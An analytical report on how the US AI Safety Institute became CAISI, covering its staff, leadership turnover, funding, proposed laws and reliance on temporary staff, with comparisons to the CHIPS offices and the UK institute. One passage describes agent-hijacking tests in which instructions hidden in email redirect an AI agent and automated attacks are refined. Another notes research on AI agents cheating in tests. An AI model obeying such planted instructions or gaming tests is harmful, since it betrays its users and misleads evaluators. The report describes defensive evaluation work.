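On June 3, 2025, three months after NIST's dismissals, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it a new list of tasks and left it inside NIST. He did not mention its staff in the announcement.

### What changed in June 2025

When a government reorganizes an office, it can change the office's name, mission, legal basis, leaders, posts or staff without changing all of them. A new name doesn't necessarily affect anyone's job, and an office can lose most of its staff without being renamed.

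| | Effect of the June 2025 reorganization |
|---|---|
| Name | "Standards and innovation" replaced "safety" |
| Mission | Six tasks, with more emphasis on foreign AI and less on risk in general |
| Legal basis | No law establishing the office, before or after |
| Leadership | No new director announced |
| Posts | No public announcement of posts created or abolished |
| People | At least one of the leaders named in 2024, Paul Christiano, stayed |

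Congress had never established AISI by law, so Lutnick could change it without asking Congress. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST," so NIST remained the employer. Its employees would ordinarily have kept their appointment types, their end dates and credit for time already served on probation, because working for a renamed office in the same agency does not require a new appointment.

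The mission changed more. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." CAISI's new list of tasks included making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." CAISI would also help write guidelines and work with other agencies on evaluations. AISI had done all of this. Most of the new tasks concerned other countries. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list left out work with civil society groups, which Rob Reich had been responsible for at AISI.

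Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

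Testing went on much as before, as MacKenzie had said, but Carvao was right about the purposes it now served. In March 2026, slides from NIST (2026) for its outside advisory committee listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which mentioned safety: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

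The reorganization did not solve the lack of permanent leaders. Slides from NIST (2025), dated a week after Lutnick's announcement, show that NIST itself had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt. Six of the seven other officials listed under leadership changes were also acting, including the chief financial officer and the chief counsel.

### Who stayed

Four of the seven leaders named in 2024 have left: Kelly, Tabassi, Reich and Russell.

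Christiano stayed on as head of AI safety through the change of administration and the institute's renaming. He still held the post in July 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September, so it is uncertain whether he is still at CAISI.

There is less evidence about the other two. Andrew Kane was CAISI's chief of staff by March 2026, so Mara Quintero Campbell no longer held that title, though she may still have worked at NIST. The last NIST plan known to list Mark Latonero as an author came out two months before the reorganization, so it does not show whether he stayed.

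NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026) describes a research scientist on CAISI's Applied Systems team who was not among the leaders announced in 2024. NIST created the page in June 2026, which suggests that Casabianca joined recently, although agencies do not always create such pages promptly. Like Christiano's page, it has the label for federal employees, which fits the earlier evidence that most of the technical staff were NIST's own employees and not on loan.

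CAISI does not publish a headcount. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, called CAISI "tiny" and noted that people had left. The last specific figure from someone who worked there came from Reich, who put the staff at 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024.

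### Agreements and projects that continued

OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the office since its time as AISI, Gizmodo noted, citing The Wall Street Journal. In March 2026 NIST's slides listed memorandums of understanding with frontier AI developers, the UK institute and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The slides describe what such agreements can provide:

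- access to models before and after release;
- confidential sharing of test results, so that developers can improve their safeguards;
- permission to break the usual terms of service, so that CAISI can try to get past a model's safeguards.

CAISI had other agreements with research groups and universities, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon. These gave it private benchmarks and data that it would otherwise have had to produce itself. The consortium continued, though NIST planned to redesign it. CAISI also still chaired the TRAINS Taskforce.

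Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on May 5 that the government had signed testing agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements without explanation. Transformer did not report that the agreements had ended.

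The work on agent hijacking is the best example of a project that survived the change. An AI agent that reads someone's email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. To test for this, the team built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first experiments in January 2025, while it was still AISI. By March 2026 it had added an automated system that generates attacks, varies the most effective ones to find better ones, and measures how much effort it takes to defeat each model. The team found that ordinary security tests often make models look more robust than they are, because real attackers adapt.

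In its slides, NIST credits the January 2025 experiments to CAISI, a name that did not exist until five months later. NIST evidently regards AISI and CAISI as one office.

### New tasks from the AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It recommended more than 90 actions to federal agencies, and over 25 of them named NIST. CAISI received 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Among other things, the plan called for:

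- national security evaluations of AI models, kept up to date;
- research on whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers;
- guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations;
- technical standards for high-security AI data centers, which CAISI would help to develop.

These tasks were more continuous than those in Biden's executive order, because new models keep appearing and each may need testing. That made them better suited to permanent staff than the one-off documents that borrowed staff such as Russell helped produce in 2024.

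By March 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, research on how AI agents cheat in tests, and draft guidelines on automated evaluation. Its request for comments on the security of AI agents had drawn about 400 submissions. It planned to issue guidelines next on agent security and on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

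Recruitment was still a concern. NIST ended the slides with three questions for its advisers, including how it could speed up "partnerships and recruitment of talented AI researchers."

### How CAISI recruits

On December 19, 2025, NIST invited AI experts to register their interest in working with CAISI through routes such as federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biology, and people experienced in measuring how AI performs in real settings. Successful candidates could work in Washington or San Francisco, where many AI companies are. NIST described CAISI as "a startup within government," much as Kelly had described AISI in 2024.

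The invitation's list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include IPA assignments. NIST generally keeps guest researchers away from companies' trade secrets, so they were better suited to helping CAISI develop the statistical methods it wanted to publish than to testing unreleased models. A collaboration with a nonprofit can provide expertise without adding anyone to CAISI's staff.

CAISI has advertised federal jobs for its core technical work. In a 2026 vacancy notice, NIST sought a "Member of Technical Staff" for the Frontier Assessment team to evaluate American and foreign models, track AI progress and brief officials. AI companies often use the same title. NIST issued the notice under its direct-hire authority, citing a severe shortage of candidates, and could fill more than one post from it.

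| Term | 2026 vacancy |
|---|---|
| Pay | NIST's bands IV and V, the top two for scientists and engineers |
| Experience | One year at a level equivalent to GS-12 for band IV, or GS-14 for band V, on the standard federal scale |
| Appointment | Can be extended up to four years without a new competition |
| Trial period | Possibly one year |
| End of the trial period | The job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest" |
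| Financial disclosure | Confidential report within 30 days of starting, then every year |

The limit on extensions indicates a term appointment rather than a permanent one. Someone who started on October 1, 2026, with a one-year trial period would need a certificate by the end of September 2027. If four years is the overall limit, they would have to find another appointment or leave by the end of September 2030. The trial period is shorter than the three years of probation that a scientist in a permanent job at NIST can face.

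The salaries of about $99,000 to $164,000 in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget request are a rough guide to the pay.

NIST classified the job as IT management, so candidates had to qualify through experience rather than with a degree. This helps skilled engineers who never finished university. A new PhD would have to show a year of relevant work, though research done for the degree might count. Candidates who answered the four optional essay questions had to certify that they had not used a language model to write the answers.

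### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. According to Transformer, the White House intervened to remove him, and people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August that "many believe" this was the reason, and cited reporting by The Washington Post. No official explanation is known.

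Ethics rules would probably have barred Burns from some decisions about Anthropic for a year. But the reported objection to him was political, so recusal would not have addressed it.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centers, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He was advising the deputy secretary of commerce when he moved to CAISI in April.

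Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on July 20, and an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Quartz (2026) noted that the department gave no reason for his resignation. A temporary appointment would explain why he left soon, but not why he left before the department had a successor ready.

Khanna's letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure. He first wrote that Fall had resigned, then asked Lutnick why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. The evidence that Burns was removed is much stronger. For Fall, the department confirmed only a resignation.

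Arvind Raman then became acting director while also running NIST. NIST (2026) announced him as its 18th director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and took over NIST on June 30, three weeks before Fall left. He therefore had to learn to run an agency of several thousand people while leading one of its most politically sensitive offices.

In July the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks." In early November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still did not have one. The technical staff kept working, but an acting director with another full-time job had less time to defend CAISI's budget or its role in decisions.

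### Funding

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI had received about the same in fiscal 2024, before the Action Plan assigned the center 17 tasks. CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their technology. Transformer estimated CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half the loan.

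The UK institute has far more funding. Transformer put it at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK's. The ratios differ mostly because of whether CAISI's funding includes the loan. Both imply similar UK funding, since six times $15 million (with the loan) is $90 million and eight times $10 million (without it) is $80 million.

Transformer also noted that the technical reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the extra money and staff help. But CAISI may also have found some, since its agreements allow results to be shared confidentially and a company may not have credited it publicly.

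Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has argued for a much larger budget. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported his estimate that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, about ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the center would benefit from more resources. Obernolte has acknowledged that nobody yet knows exactly how much money it needs.

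### Bills to establish CAISI in law

A law establishing CAISI would prevent a future Secretary of Commerce from abolishing it, and could set its duties and hiring powers. Lawmakers have proposed several versions. None is known to have advanced further than the AI Security and Innovation Act, which received a committee vote.

The broadest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2 from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI could pay "critical technical experts" more than the usual government limits allow. One section would move CAISI out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department and have it license the private organizations that audit AI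 models.

The draft ran into trouble because most Democrats opposed overriding state AI laws, as it would have done to many of them. Its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* on one of these parts, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

The part most relevant to CAISI's staff is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Obernolte introduced it on June 18, with both Republican and Democratic cosponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Its main provisions are:

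- **Name and place:** the office would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, still within NIST.
- **Director:** the Secretary would have to appoint one within three months.
- **Experts:** the Secretary could hire up to 15 outside the normal rules on appointments and pay, with salaries up to the Vice President's.
- **Money:** Congress could provide $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.
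- **Powers:** the center could not regulate companies.
- **End date:** the section would expire five years after it became law.

The 15 experts could make a large difference to such a small office. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew the amendment because he did not know the right number. He also withdrew an amendment to raise the budget to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the bill from going above $20 million. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, the committee's chairman said that CAISI's funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

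Even the $20 million is not guaranteed, because the bill would only authorize the spending and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill also has an end date. If the President signed it in December 2026, CAISI's legal basis would expire in December 2031 unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would allow CAISI to continue using temporary staff. The Secretary would have to report each year on gaps in CAISI's workforce, with any recommendations for filling them through fellowships or "temporary rotational assignments" from other agencies or outside organizations. The director could also exchange staff with similar institutes in other countries, except foreign adversaries.

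A Senate bill, S. 3952, would tighten control of such arrangements. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government. The bill's text from the U.S. Congress has a section on certifying and auditing them. This comes closer to the outside scrutiny of staff loans that Senator Ted Cruz wanted in 2024. The bill would also establish CAISI at NIST and extend NIST's power to hire critical technical experts through 2035.

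### The June 2026 order and the limits on publishing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government early access to new models. CAISI had been testing models before their release for some time. But according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the order made the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up a classified testing process.

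It is hard to tell how much work the order added. According to Gizmodo's account of the Journal's reporting, some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, although CAISI would continue to test models internally and help other agencies. In October, Reuters described CAISI as having a role in the government's testing of frontier models before release. CAISI may therefore have had more models to test and less control over how the government used the results.

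That month, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer found that senior White House and Treasury officials had more influence over the outcome, and that the evaluations made little difference.

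That same month, Transformer reported, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban was partial at first. In July CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST's website has a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released in mid-June. Khanna complained that CAISI's recent evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, though the Action Plan had asked for research on both. By November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

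This may make it harder to recruit researchers, who often build their reputations through publications. Confidential work can still attract people who want access to unreleased models or hope to influence national security policy.

### Another new name and closer ties to the White House

By October 2026 the office had a third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes almost the same mission as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI." The change probably follows a September order telling agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence," President Trump's preferred term. It may matter more to NIST that the new list refers only to "NIST staff," while the 2025 list named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory as CAISI's partner on standards.

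Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The report did not name the three officials.

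The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November, citing two former officials who said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this could lead the government to alter or play down test results to please the technology industry. Others thought that CAISI might gain influence, and perhaps more money. Both are possible, but because CAISI had largely stopped publishing, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed its findings.

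Neither account says whether the three officials went to the White House on detail or took new jobs there. A detail would mean CAISI was lending some of its most senior people while it had no permanent director, and new jobs would leave NIST with three posts to fill.

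## Does temporary staffing make a public body fragile?

AISI's history seems to support a simple argument against relying on temporary staff:

1. Temporary routes bring experts into government faster than permanent hiring does.
2. People who come in that way leave sooner or are easier to remove.
3. Their knowledge and contacts leave with them.
4. A public body that depends on them is therefore fragile.

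A public body can be fragile in three ways. It can lose its staff. It can keep its staff but lose the ability to do its work, for instance if developers stop sharing their models. Or someone with authority over it can replace its mandate. AISI did better on some of these than on others.

### Whether temporary routes are faster

Loans let AISI bring in staff during NIST's hiring freeze, but LawAI found that one kind, the IPA assignment, can take up to a year to arrange. Part of that delay occurs only once for each nonprofit. A nonprofit that has never lent anyone must first prove its status to the agency, and it cannot do so until there is a candidate. The certification is then permanent and may be valid across the government, so later loans from the same nonprofit should be faster to arrange.

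Permanent hiring can also be quick when there is money for it. NIST began staffing its CHIPS offices in September 2022. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024), NIST had hired 149 people for them by September 11, 2023, against a goal of 135 by the end of the month. By mid-January 2024 the total was 187, plus 13 on detail. Special hiring powers covered temporary, term and permanent jobs. Four personnel specialists worked only on CHIPS hiring, with three more in reserve.

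The CHIPS program had $50 billion, and AISI had roughly $10 million. Borrowing staff probably appealed to AISI mainly because it required no vacancy and sometimes no salary, rather than because it was fast.

### Who left, and who could have been removed

The risk that staff will leave early is separate from the risk that they are easy to remove. Rob Reich left when his loan to the institute ended, but Elham Tabassi, a career official, left at about the same time, and Paul Christiano, who joined in 2024, stayed. The probationary staff were easy to remove, but most of them were not meant to be temporary.

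The institute's size also changed less than the turmoil of 2025 suggests. Reich remembered 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024, and LawAI put CAISI's staff at "slightly over 20" in November 2025. There could have been a lot of turnover between those dates, or growth in late 2024 followed by losses, but the similar totals are hard to reconcile with the claim that AISI lost most of its staff.

People can also leave in large numbers without anyone dismissing them. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024. LawAI reported that a number of them had since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, which paid employees for some months after they agreed to leave.

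The best evidence for the argument is the dismissal plan of February 2025, even though NIST cut 73 people instead of the reported 497. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball called the threat "existential" for AISI because virtually all of its staff were on probation. Such a threat matters more than ordinary turnover because it can remove most of the staff at once. Suppose an office has 20 employees, each with a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year for unrelated reasons. It loses four people a year on average, and the chance of losing 15 or more in one year is less than one in a million. If instead nobody leaves voluntarily but there is a 20 percent chance that a single order will dismiss everyone, the average loss is still four, but the chance of losing 15 or more is 20 percent.

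AISI was closer to the second case, because one rule applied to almost everyone. Loans spread the risk better because each has its own end date and involves a different home employer, and an order to dismiss probationary employees does not apply to a professor on an IPA detail. If NIST had carried out the whole plan, borrowed staff might have been among the few people left at AISI, but they would still have returned to their home employers within a few years.

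### What happened to the work

GAO found that NIST's small, specialized workforce had "unique institutional knowledge" that was hard to replace quickly. The finding covered the whole agency, most of whose scientists were not on loan. Tabassi probably took more knowledge of NIST with her than Reich did after nine months, so a permanent appointment does not guarantee that knowledge will stay.

AISI's testing and its agreements with developers survived the departures of early 2025, which would make sense if the people who ran the tests mostly stayed. Their survival is weaker evidence of what would have happened if those people had left too.

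The effect of temporary staffing on personal contacts is harder to judge because CAISI's mission no longer included Reich's work with civil society groups. Even a permanent official in his job would have lost that role.

CAISI's later difficulties had little to do with expiring appointments. The ban on publishing its assessments limited what it could do but removed no employees, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have changed its mandate in June 2025 even if all its staff had been permanent.

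### The CHIPS offices

The CHIPS offices, unlike AISI, were backed by a law and had a great deal of money. They also had few borrowed staff. In January 2024, only 13 of the 200 people working there, or 6.5 percent, were on detail. The inspector general's staffing table does not divide the other 187 into temporary, term and permanent employees.

The inspector general criticized NIST for hiring quickly without a comprehensive workforce plan. Such a plan would have compared the offices' existing skills with those they needed, examined their vacancies and assessed the risk of leaving posts unfilled. The offices expected to grow to 284 people and still had 97 vacancies. Officials said they had not had time for a full plan and already knew recruitment was a risk, although the same program required companies applying for factory subsidies to submit workforce plans.

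In May 2024, the inspector general recommended that the offices write a plan and that NIST apply the lessons to future hiring. NIST agreed to both recommendations. AISI was recruiting at the time, so it could have been among the first to benefit.

The law and the money did not protect the CHIPS offices in 2025. They lost 42 people in NIST's March dismissals, more than AISI's entire staff. On March 31 an executive order created the United States Investment Accelerator at the Commerce Department, and the new office took over responsibility for the CHIPS Program Office, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. The subsidies continued under different management. Congress had given the money to the department, which had been running the program through NIST, so the President could reorganize the program without a new law.

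A workforce plan might have helped managers identify which of the people they were about to lose would be hardest to replace, but it would not have prevented either event.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, dates from the same month as AISI and also relied on temporary staff from early on. A 2024 advertisement for technical staff offered temporary contracts, loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months. A secondment, like an IPA assignment, lets a person work for the government while keeping a job elsewhere. In an undated advertisement for another post, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute asked recruits to commit to at least 24 months and four days a week. In November 2026, its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still mentioned secondments, along with consulting contracts and ordinary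 employment.

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, helped the institute with its hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute approached it in 2024 because it wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields. The institute also pays these recruits more than ordinary civil service salaries allow. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers, lists pay from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance." The employer adds a pension contribution of 28.97 percent of the base, or about £21,600.

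The top salary is $188,500 at an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The highest salary in NIST's fiscal 2025 request for AI staff was about $164,000. The difference helps with recruiting but is small compared with what AI companies pay.

Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, moved to the UK institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he thought he could have more influence in government, where few senior researchers worked on technical questions close to policy, and that he found it a relief to do safety work that did not speed up AI development. He did not give pay as a reason. Someone who joins for these reasons may accept a lower salary, but may also be quicker to leave if the government changes the institute's purpose.

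Irving became chief scientist. By November 2026 the careers page described him as the "former" chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as the "former" research director. Better pay and funding therefore did not keep every leader in place, though the page does not explain why the two gave up these posts, and two senior people are too few to measure retention among the whole staff.

The AI Security Institute's top management also changed, but the institute filled the posts. Its *Director AISI* advertised the director's job in June 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI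 Security Institute* (2026). CAISI had only an acting director that month.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its most serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Its researchers kept their jobs throughout, but could not do an important part of their work during that time.

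The British institute's mandate has also depended on ministers. Peter Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that he had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In 2026 a new government decided to disband the institute's parent department and move the department's work into a larger one. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, expected the new department to take 12 months to start working properly and asked for reassurance that the institute would not be slowed down.

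| | AISI and CAISI | CHIPS offices | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly new NIST employees, with some loans | New employees, with few details | Employees, secondments and contracts |
| People lost | Several leaders; no known dismissals in March 2025 | 42 dismissed in March 2025 | Chief scientist and research director left those posts |
| Ability to work | Testing continued; publishing later stopped | Subsidy payments continued | No new models for 17 days in 2026 |
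| Mandate | Changed by the Commerce Secretary in June 2025 | Program office placed under a new body in March 2025 | Renamed in 2025; parent department disbanded in 2026 |

Three cases cannot settle the question, especially as the bodies differ so much in size and purpose. But the body with the fewest staff known to be on loan had the most dismissals, and political leaders reorganized or redirected all three. Temporary staffing makes a body more likely to lose people, but it explains much less about whether the body can do its work and almost nothing about whether it keeps its mandate.

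### The case for rotation

Some turnover is useful in a field that changes this quickly. Tarassenko told the Lords that 12 months was "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models." He was warning about delay, but his estimate also supports short appointments. By his count, a two-year loan spans six generations of models, and someone away from a leading laboratory for that long may have missed a lot.

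LawAI makes a similar case for bringing in outsiders. The newest expertise is mostly in companies, and the government cannot afford to employ hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries. Top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight figures a year. At $1 million each, ten of them would use up CAISI's entire $10 million for fiscal 2026. Someone who would not accept lower government pay for a whole career may still accept it for two years.

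However, LawAI was mainly concerned with emergencies lasting days or weeks, and it also considers permanent capacity important. It found that organizational work such as project management is hard to do well on a short appointment, so established staff may need to learn more about AI instead. People from different specialties also need time to develop a common technical language, which often takes longer than a crisis lasts. This favors keeping a permanent core of staff and rotating some of the technical experts, but AISI was too new to have such a core.

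The government could also lose borrowed experts when it needs them most. LawAI warned that in an AI emergency, a university or research group might recall its expert because it needed that person too. One expert told LawAI that even in normal times, academics can struggle to get leave for an IPA assignment.

LawAI suggested that Congress consider letting AI companies lend staff too. The Defense Department has had an exchange program with companies since Congress approved one in the fiscal 2017 defense bill. Borrowing from AI companies would have given AISI access to the best source of people with direct experience of frontier models. It would also have greatly strengthened the objections to outside pay, since a company could have been paying someone who tested its competitors' models. LawAI's proposed safeguards include shorter assignments, disclosure to Congress and a ban on policy decisions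 by borrowed staff. The ban would not remove the conflict of interest in testing, so the agency would also have to keep borrowed staff away from their employer's models and those of its rivals.

Using contractors instead can weaken an agency in the long run. Candice Wright of GAO argued in *Hiring for the Future of the Science and Technology Enterprise*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that agencies often turn to contractors because federal hiring is cumbersome, and then fall further behind in building their own skills. An agency also needs its own experts to judge whether a contractor's work is good.

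Flexibility also has a democratic justification. The Biden administration created AISI without a law, and voters then elected a president with different priorities. An institute that could ignore that result would be hard to justify. This is a good defense of Lutnick's right to change the mission in June 2025, whatever one thinks of the new mission, but a much weaker one of the February plan, which selected people by how recently NIST had appointed them. A government can redirect an office and still keep the people who know how to test models, as this one largely did.

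### What the remedies would have prevented in 2025

A law establishing AISI and listing its tasks could have stopped Lutnick from dropping some of them by announcement. It would not have protected employees on probation, as the CHIPS dismissals show. The law's hiring rules would also matter. LawAI recommends a special power to hire emergency staff, exempt from the usual rules on both appointment and dismissal. That may suit people who serve for a few weeks, but if Congress used it to staff a permanent institute, experts would be easier to remove as well as to hire.

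Steady funding would have helped AISI less in February 2025 than in later years. If Congress had funded NIST's 44 requested positions on the first day of fiscal 2025, anyone new to government who filled one would have had less than five months' service when the dismissal plan became public. AISI would have had more staff, but also more people on probation. Over time, those employees would have gained full job protection, and NIST could have paid replacements for borrowed staff whose loans had ended.

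Turning loans into permanent jobs has a similar problem. When Conrad Stosz moved to a full-time job, the institute kept his knowledge of the executive order. But OPM discourages permanent offers to people on IPA assignments. If Reich had accepted one in late 2024, he would probably have started a probationary period just before the government began listing probationary employees for dismissal. Conversion works best when the person can finish probation before a change of government. That was impossible at an institute that named its first leaders nine months before the election.

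Staggered end dates would have prevented few of the losses in early 2025, because only Reich's departure is known to have followed a loan schedule. Elizabeth Kelly and Tabassi did not leave because a loan ended. Staggering is more useful for an established team. If four experts on two-year loans start six months apart, for example, only one leaves every six months, and the other three remain to help the replacement.

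Staggered hiring does little to protect probationary staff unless probation is also short. Suppose NIST hires a third of an office's scientists in each of three years. At the end of the third year, about a third of them would still be on probation, and therefore easy to dismiss, if probation lasted one year. Nearly all of them would be if it lasted three. Three years is the maximum, so NIST could probably choose a shorter period for AI evaluators without a new law. A shorter period would have helped many of AISI's staff by the summer of 2025, but not in February.

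Handover records could have preserved some of what Reich knew about civil society groups and what Kelly knew about the companies, including informal understandings that were not in any signed agreement. But someone has to receive and use the records, and CAISI began without a permanent director. Good records would have been more useful in 2026, when CAISI had three heads in four months.

A workforce plan would have cost less than the other remedies, and NIST could have written one without asking Congress. With a plan, managers could have seen in 2024 that a single decision might remove almost everyone who tested models. They could also have had a list of essential staff ready when OPM told agencies to dismiss probationary employees who were not "mission critical." LawAI recommends that agencies keep inventories of their AI experts' skills and security clearances, which would serve much the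 same purpose. NIST spared its technical staff anyway, so a plan might not have changed the outcome in March 2025, but it would have made that outcome less dependent on hurried decisions.

In February 2023, before AISI existed, GAO recommended that NIST adopt an agency-wide workforce plan and a system for preparing successors. NIST planned to put both in place in fiscal 2024 and 2025. By March 2026, it expected to finish them that September.
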